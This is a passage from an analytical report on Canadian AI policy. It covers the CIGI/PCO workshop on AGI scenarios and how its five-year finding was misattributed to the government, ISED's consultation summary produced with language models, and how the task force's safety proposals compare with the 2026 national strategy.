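| Prepare now for a full range of scenarios | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AGI or ASI could arrive within five years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prevent AGI until a legitimate process finds its risk tolerable | Yes | Ways to control, slow or pause work on AGI | Licensing, and agreements to avoid rogue ASI |
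| Protocols for sabotage and retaliation between AI powers | Yes | Yes | General discussion of deterrence |
| Incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes, with wide support |

The participants recommended urgent preparation, and many of their proposals assume superintelligence is possible. But the appendix contains no estimate of when AGI or ASI might arrive. The participants didn't need one, because the organisers had already set every scenario in 2030, five years after the workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain in a footnote that they picked the date for the exercise and could have used 2027 or 2035. If they had picked 2035, the same discussions might have produced a finding about the next ten years.

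The five-year claim may still be right. Cass-Beggs and da Mota support it with statements from AI companies, prediction markets and independent experts, and they warn that companies may exaggerate their progress. This evidence comes from the literature, and the attendance of 30 people at the Ottawa workshop doesn't strengthen it.

The summary also credits workshop participants with the proposals on preventing AGI and on sabotage, which go further than anything in the appendix. Participants may have raised them without anyone recording it. But the sabotage proposal appears in almost the same form in the middle part, and a footnote links it to a 2025 paper on deterrence by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The summary leaves out incident reporting, one of the few ideas the appendix describes as widely supported.

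The summary strongly emphasizes international cooperation, which CIGI already wanted. Cass-Beggs runs CIGI's Global AI Risks Initiative, which aims to advance international governance of AI, and in 2024 he had co-written *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which proposes a treaty. Participants also called for cooperation in most of their discussions, so the emphasis reflects their views as well as the conclusion he had reached before he met them.

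Readers can't see exactly what the participants read. The published text of "AI Stall" describes AI in 2030 as only slightly better than in 2026, but a table in the same report compares it with 2025. The middle part cites research from as recently as February 2026. Cass-Beggs and da Mota evidently updated the background paper after the workshop, which makes it more useful to new readers but less reliable as a record of what shaped the discussion.

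### How the finding came to look like the government's view

In August 2026 the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, published a forum called *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*. One contributor, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security, wrote that the Privy Council Office had co-hosted a scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation. He said the exercise introduced officials to the most serious dangers of advanced AI and "concluded governments must prepare now" for AI that would match or surpass people within five years.

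Devlen's sentence is close to the executive summary and, read literally, reports what the exercise concluded. But it begins with the PCO and mentions only officials, not the researchers and company representatives who also took part. It also drops the word "possibility" and the notice that the report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organisations. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the prime minister's department expects superhuman AI within five years, although nothing public shows that the PCO has adopted the think tank's forecast.

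Devlen argued that Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 neglected the gravest risks. The strategy did promise C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and work with security agencies, according to Mondaq's *Canada's AI For All Strategy*. The government would have ignored its own advice if the PCO had reached the conclusion itself, but if CIGI reached it, the government only disagreed with a think tank or hadn't yet decided. An official who reads both the report and the forum may count them as two independent sources for the five-year claim, although the forum depends on the report.

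The rest of the appendix shows why the attribution can't be right. Some participants at the same event said that Chinese superintelligence would mean the end of the world, but nobody would claim that the Canadian government has concluded this. Officials can speak openly at such workshops partly because nobody will treat their remarks as policy. If commentators start doing so, departments will have a reason to send people who say less.

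A more careful label might have helped. The report's cover names the PCO as co-host in large type, while the notice about participants' views is in the preface. The entry in AI Safety Gov Tracker's *AI and National Security* is tagged "federal-government", which is accurate about the co-host but doesn't show who wrote the recommendations. Da Mota contributed to the same forum as Devlen but wrote about keeping human judgement and trustworthy knowledge in public institutions, and did not mention the workshop.

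At a conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, was asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He replied, "We take all the risks seriously," CityNews reported. His answer did not endorse the workshop's finding, but ministers often avoid such questions for political reasons, so it is only weak evidence that the government had not adopted the workshop's position.

### Looking for an effect on Canadian policy

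Participants could take ideas from the workshop back to their departments in March 2025, and they later saw a draft of the report. Everyone else had to wait for the published report, which appeared in 2026, at least ten months after the workshop. Any effect on policy in 2025 would therefore have come through people who attended or saw a draft, and the evidence would mostly be in internal files.

General web and news searches turn up no Canadian government document that cites the workshop, though parliamentary records and intelligence agency reports may still contain a reference. Devlen noted that more than thirty MPs and senators had called superintelligence a national security priority, but he didn't connect their position to the workshop. Apart from his article, the clearest public use of the report is a Meetup event notice that builds on it to advocate a coalition of middle powers to address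 global risks from AI.

The closest institutional link is to Policy Horizons Canada, whose staff ran two of the breakout groups. In February 2026 the agency published *Foresight on AI*, which contains four scenarios of its own and offers them "not as predictions" but as tools for questioning assumptions. Its staff may have drawn on what they learned in Ottawa, but writing scenarios is the agency's job, so it would probably have produced some anyway.

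The security agencies' public statements in early 2026 were about more ordinary uses of AI. Castanet's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* describes an intelligence service testing AI for transcription and translation, and a cyber agency using it to classify malware. Agencies rarely publish their thinking about future threats, so these statements don't show that they had ignored the workshop.

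Devlen had hoped that the government's national security strategy would address the risks he described. The strategy came out on 29 October 2026 and lists frontier AI as a challenge alongside great-power rivalry, climate change and pandemics, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre*. In it, the government also promises to expand the use of AI in intelligence work, according to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026). Neither account mentions AGI or the workshop.

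Defence24's *Canada focuses on sovereignty. Carney announces the 'Plan for a stronger Canada'* quotes the strategy's commitment to prepare for "all scenarios up to and including war". This resembles the workshop's call to prepare for a full range of scenarios, but it is ordinary defence language and doesn't need an AI workshop to explain it. The Privy Council Office (PCO) had also been thinking about sudden advances in AI for years. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) warned of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that could cause strategic surprise. If a later document repeats that concern, it more likely came from the PCO's own analysts than from CIGI. The concern may also help explain why the PCO agreed to co-host the workshop.

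Two international initiatives resemble the participants' proposals more closely. Those who discussed "AI Stall" wanted allies to share information and evaluate AI systems together. In October 2026 Canada and the UK agreed to share more information on frontier AI and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. The agreement renewed a May 2024 partnership, which came ten months before the workshop.

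Participants in the American "Hyperpower" discussion had suggested new international bodies to govern superintelligence. By late 2026 Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney were promoting a global "technology stability board", and on 3 December Solomon said that creating one had become more urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). The proposed board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and which Carney once chaired, so his career explains the idea better than the workshop does.

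The new urgency also comes from a cyberattack that the government had disclosed days earlier. Attackers who appeared to be using AI tools had broken into its networks, and Carney warned that such threats would increase, according to Gulf News' *AI-assisted hackers target Canadian government, compromising data*. The breach affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents in an export control system.

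## Canada's AI Strategy Task Force and a summary written with language models

In September 2025, six months after the Ottawa workshop, the Canadian government began a much larger exercise to prepare a new national AI strategy. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced an expert task force and a month of public consultation. The department in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), used four language models to help analyse the results and write them up. It also published the experts' reports and the public's answers, so outsiders could check its summary against them. The government released the strategy on 4 June 2026.

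### Thirty days for experts and the public

Solomon asked task force members to consult their networks, suggest "bold, practical" ideas and report back in November, according to Global News. The 28 members covered eight themes. Four of them worked on safe AI and public trust, according to ISED's *AI Strategy Task Force*:

- Mary Wells, dean of engineering at the University of Waterloo
- Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI company Cohere
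- Taylor Owen, who directs a centre on media, technology and democracy
- Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student at the University of Toronto

Three more members worked on security: Shelly Bruce, a former head of Canada's signals intelligence agency and now a fellow at CIGI, which co-hosted the Ottawa workshop; Sam Ramadori, who helps run LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety non-profit; and James Neufeld, who runs the company samdesk. The other 21 worked on research, adoption, commercialisation, investment, skills and infrastructure.

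The task force list that the Government of Canada (2025) published at the launch included no Black members, and Adeyemi was not on it. According to Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the government added her after a group of Black academics complained to the minister and the prime minister. Some members wrote more than one report, for a total of 32.

The public consultation ran from 1 to 31 October and was the largest in the department's history. More than 11,300 participants gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, according to ISED's official summary, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Three of the questions were about safe AI and public trust. None asked whether the government should promote AI, and one asked what support would make Canadian companies "own the podium".

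The participants volunteered, so they weren't a representative sample of Canadians. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* states that 35% came from IT, technology or cybersecurity, but only 1,860 people named a sector. The figure therefore represents 645 people, or less than 6% of all participants.

### How the models produced the summary

In December 2025 Solomon said that an internal AI platform was translating and summarising the comments, as Karadeglija (2025), in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*, reported. The department described the process more fully when it published the summary in early February 2026:

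1. It ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment.
2. It put them through its own "classification pipeline", which used Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. The department also classified each answer by question, subject and sentiment.
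3. Staff reviewed the output at several stages, and the department reported a success rate of at least 90% in sorting answers.
4. It analysed the 32 task force reports in the same way. Outside researchers had suggested how to include them, partly to help find significant minority opinions.
5. Staff drafted the summary from the pipeline's output, with some of it "paraphrased or taken directly".

The published summary repeats the paragraph disclosing the last step, almost word for word, immediately after it first appears. The repetition is harmless, but it suggests that nobody proofread the page carefully. Cohere's model also helped to summarise a report by Cohere's chief AI officer. There is no evidence that this affected the result, and the use of three other models made such an effect less likely.

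If the 90% success rate applied to every answer, as many as 6,460 could still have been in the wrong category. Mistakes on this scale matter most for rare opinions. For example, if 20 out of 1,000 answers opposed any use of AI by government, a pipeline that is right 90% of the time would sort 18 of them correctly but misplace 98 of the other 980. If one in ten of those 98 ended up in the category for opposition, it would contain about 28 answers, and more than a third of them wouldn't belong there.

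The rate also applies only to sorting. Staff or models could still have exaggerated how much people agreed when summarizing correctly sorted answers.

### What the department disclosed

ISED named its models, admitted using text they generated, and released the survey data along with all 32 reports. Scassa, a legal scholar who criticised much of the consultation, credited the department for this. She thought it would be astonishing if governments had not already used such tools on other consultations without telling anyone. Because ISED published the data immediately, critics could test the summary without filing freedom of information requests.

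The department did not publish the prompts, explain how it measured success or say which passages came from a model. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost also asked what thresholds the pipeline used and how staff checked its output. She noted that respondents could not opt out of language models processing their answers, and that three of the four models came from American companies. The department called the pipeline "internal" but didn't explain whether any data had left Canada.

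The most serious omission was the number of people who held each view. Officials who summarised the UK's meetings before the Bletchley summit had no such numbers, but ISED had sorted the answers by theme and could have counted them with little extra work. Instead it wrote that respondents "strongly emphasized" one point and that "many" expressed another. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that readers couldn't tell who held these views, or how many did. When the news site later asked how the department had weighted the responses, a spokesperson for the minister referred it to the summary and the data file.

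### Did the summary exaggerate agreement?

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, put all 32 task force reports into ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, he concluded that the department had consistently softened the experts' advice. Their warnings about Canada's slow pace became a list of balanced priorities, and their disputes over regulation largely disappeared.

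Geist also relied on language models, so his method shares some of the weaknesses of ISED's. The instructions may explain part of the difference, because a model will usually find some of whatever it is asked to look for. Geist asked for disagreements, while ISED used its models to "identify common themes".

A human reading supports much of his argument, however. For BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force*, a reporter read all 348 pages. Members broadly agreed that Canada was strong in research and weak in commercialisation and computing power, but they disagreed about the remedies. Sonia Sennik, who runs a start-up programme, wanted "procurement over grants", and Neufeld thought grants often tied up talent in "zombie" companies. ISED reported that members wanted better procurement, but it listed grants among the investments they supported and didn't mention this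 criticism. David Naylor, a former university president, advised against creating any new agencies for AI, while Adeyemi, Owen and Wells each proposed one.

The clearest example is regulation. ISED reported "widespread support" among the task force for ethical safeguards and streamlined rules, including risk assessments. But the official summary omits two objections that Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada's AI task force is split*. Daniel Debow, who chairs the pro-business group Build Canada, wanted the government to "avoid new regulations". Benjamin Bergen, then head of a lobby group for growing technology firms, thought it was too late to shape the most advanced models and too early to regulate future uses.

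BetaKit also tried to supply the missing numbers for the public's answers. It drew up lists of keywords for four themes and used a short computer program to count how often they appeared. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* gives the results:

| Subject | Official wording | Independent count |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and harms | People were "divided", with no figures | 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms |
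| Productivity | Respondents "stressed" uses of AI that improve it | 21% of entries mentioned it |
| Environment | "A major concern for many" | 27% of entries mentioned it |
| Regulation, among task force members | "Widespread support" for safeguards and streamlined rules | Three of 28 members' main ideas included new laws or regulators to deal with AI's harms; one member's opposed new rules |

The last row is a count from BetaKit's list of about three ideas per member, so it leaves out proposals further down in the reports. The keyword figures are also rough. BetaKit gives 34.6% for harms in one place and 32% in another, and the productivity figure would include someone who wrote that AI would never improve productivity. It is unclear whether an "entry" was one answer or everything a person submitted. If it was one answer, far more than 21% of people could have mentioned productivity somewhere.

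The questions also affected the count, because several used words such as "industry" and "investment", which respondents were likely to repeat. Only one of the 26 questions used any form of the word "ethics", yet that word family was the most common in the answers. This makes the concern about harms harder to dismiss as an effect of the survey.

The summary may be most misleading where it combines the views of the public and the experts. The department reported a "general consensus among participants" that trust in AI depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance. The public may well have agreed. Owen's *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* cites polling in which 85% of Canadians wanted government oversight of AI. Task force members agreed that trust was important but not on how much regulation it required, so "consensus" describes the public's views much better than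 theirs.

The summary's conclusion also leaves out some of the public's firmer demands. In the body, many respondents want "strict regulation" of generative AI and penalties for companies that break the rules. The conclusion instead mentions certification, audits and AI literacy, which Scassa called a "rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway. She overlooked the conclusion's call for strict liability laws, but she is right that the penalties and strict regulation are missing.

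### The department's case for its method

ISED argued that the models allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting" months faster than traditional methods. It used human reviewers and outside advice, and it said the work complied with the Treasury Board's guidance on AI in government. The claim about speed is plausible. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 2,150 hours to read all 64,600 answers, which is more than a year of full-time work. Ten people could finish the reading in about six weeks, but they would still have to agree on categories, sort the answers and write the report.

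The summary acknowledges the division between optimists and sceptics, and it warns that its conclusions do not give a "granular view" of the consultation. The lawyer Carole Piovesan, who took part in an earlier federal consultation, told BetaKit that such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". The summaries from Bletchley show that human officials also soften disagreements, so officials might have produced a similar text without language models.

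None of this explains why the department left out the counts. Staff could have read a random sample of 1,000 answers in about 33 hours and estimated how common each view was among the answers to within about three percentage points. They could also have used the sample to check the pipeline. The claim to be "unbiased" is harder to defend, because the department didn't publish enough for anyone to test it. Scassa warned that describing a technical process can give readers a misleading impression of scientific rigour.

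### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Before the consultation closed, more than 150 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Solomon. They included the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, the digital rights group OpenMedia and dozens of academics. They wanted a longer deadline, a more representative task force and a new survey, because they thought the existing one favoured particular outcomes. The group behind the letter said it would boycott the consultation. The task force's deadline slipped, but the public got no extension.

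The boycott probably made the official data less critical of AI, because the people most worried about surveillance, discrimination and workers' rights were among the most likely to stay away. Even so, about a third of the entries included language about harms. Scassa noted that the official summary doesn't mention the controversy, so a reader wouldn't know that some critics were missing.

Some of the signatories set up a People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026. They published a guide to help people hold small consultations at work, in schools or in their communities. The consultation drew 65 submissions, which the organisers sent to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association asked for mandatory human rights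 assessments of public-sector AI, and another group suggested taxing companies that benefit from adopting AI.

Comparing 65 submissions with 11,300 would be unfair, since one submission could come from a whole meeting. But the organisers had little chance of changing the strategy by then, as Solomon said in April that it was "ready to go". The official strategy includes neither the mandatory assessments nor the tax.

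### The safety proposals and the 2026 strategy

Accounts by Hemmadi and BetaKit, together with the abstract of Owen's report, show what the task force proposed on safety. Some of the ideas came from members assigned to other themes, such as Olivier Blais, who co-founded an AI consultancy, and Cari Covent, a technology executive. The table compares the main proposals with ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026):

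| Proposal | Proposed by | Result | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trust label for AI products | Blais | Adopted | A Canada Trusted AI Certification programme |
| A coalition of middle powers that pools AI resources | Ramadori | Adopted | Expansion of an alliance launched with Germany |
| An online harms law that covers AI, with a new commission | Owen | Partly adopted | Online safety laws and a promise of safe chatbots, but no commission |
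| Chatbot rules to protect children | Adeyemi | Partly adopted | The same general promise, without specific rules |
| Disclosure of AI use, and human review of important automated decisions | Owen | Partly adopted | Work on transparency and watermarking, but no general right to human review |
| Security work for the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Bruce | Partly adopted | C$50 million for the institute, and separate promises on security |
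| A shared list of measurable risks, with guidance on reporting them | Pineau | Partly adopted | Money for the institute to track risks and evaluate models, but no shared list |
| Government contracts that favour safe and ethical firms | Wells, Covent | Partly adopted | Standards for the AI that government buys, but a preference only for Canadian firms |
| Bans on unacceptable uses | Adeyemi, Wells | Absent | None |
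| A new AI regulator or equity commission | Wells, Adeyemi | Absent | None |
| Minimum security rules and compulsory incident reports for large models | Bruce | Absent | A mention of incident reporting, but no duty to report |
| A national system to investigate AI accidents | Covent | Absent | None |
| An offer to host the next major AI safety meeting | Bruce | Absent | None |

The government adopted a certification programme and an international alliance but left out the new regulators, the bans and most of the duties on developers. American senators had made similar choices in their 2024 roadmap. But Canada's strategy also promises privacy and online safety laws, which could still impose substantial duties, depending on details Parliament has not yet seen.

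Many of the matches are weak evidence that the task force influenced the government, because the ideas or institutions predated it. Owen wanted to amend the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, two government bills that had died in Parliament before Solomon appointed him. He had already advised the Liberal government on online harms. By February 2026 Solomon had promised a new privacy bill. Many members wanted a public register of government AI systems, and a beta version appeared in the autumn of 2025, while the task force was still working.

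The Canadian AI Safety Institute was not a new idea either. In February 2025 the government had set up an expert group under Bengio to advise it, according to ISED's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. The C$50 million will help it track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models openly. Bruce's advice may have helped secure the money, but the institute and its advisers also had reason to ask for it. The sum equals the strategy's budget for a programme to help artists use AI and is one-fourteenth of the C$700 million for giving smaller companies affordable computing power.

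Members of the public and businesses had both asked for certification, so the government could have adopted it without reading Blais's report. Debow, Owen and Pineau also agreed that Canada's failed AI law shouldn't be revived. Debow feared that complex rules would slow AI adoption, Owen preferred amended versions of the online harms and privacy bills to a separate AI law, and Pineau wanted to start from existing laws. But Solomon had already suggested that he wouldn't bring the law back wholesale, so their advice may not have changed his plans either.

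Ramadori's proposed coalition is a more distinctive match. He suggested that middle powers pool capital, compute and research so that they depend less on the US and China. The government describes its Sovereign Technology Alliance as a coalition of democracies that pool research, talent, compute and purchasing power, as an alternative to dominant companies. Canada and Germany launched the alliance in February 2026, a few months after Ramadori submitted his report, which would be fast for an international agreement that began with his suggestion. Canada had also signed 11 recent partnerships that covered AI, possibly including the one with Germany, so officials were already thinking along these lines. Dated records of the talks with Germany could settle whether they began before his report.

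The strategy also features Cohere and LawZero, two organisations with people on the task force. It presents them together as evidence that Canada is at the frontier of AI, and promises to support Canadian models "built with safety at their core". Patrick Pichette, whose investment firm has a stake in Cohere, had recommended that the government back national champions such as Cohere. Both organisations were prominent enough to appear in the strategy without help from the task force, but Pichette's advice would have benefited his firm.

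Public acknowledgements of the task force are general. *Building trust with the public is important for implementing AI strategy* (CTV News, 2026) describes it as having "helped create" the strategy. In his introduction to the strategy, Solomon listed the task force's insights among the contributions the government received and wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices", but the document doesn't credit any proposal to a member. BetaKit had noted in February that the official summary repeated much of what Solomon and Prime Minister Mark Carney were advocating before the consultation, including sovereign computing power and better access to capital.

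Solomon also called the strategy "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". A few pages later, the government cites a survey in which 34% of Canadians thought AI was good for society, 36% thought it was harmful and half saw it as a threat to humanity.
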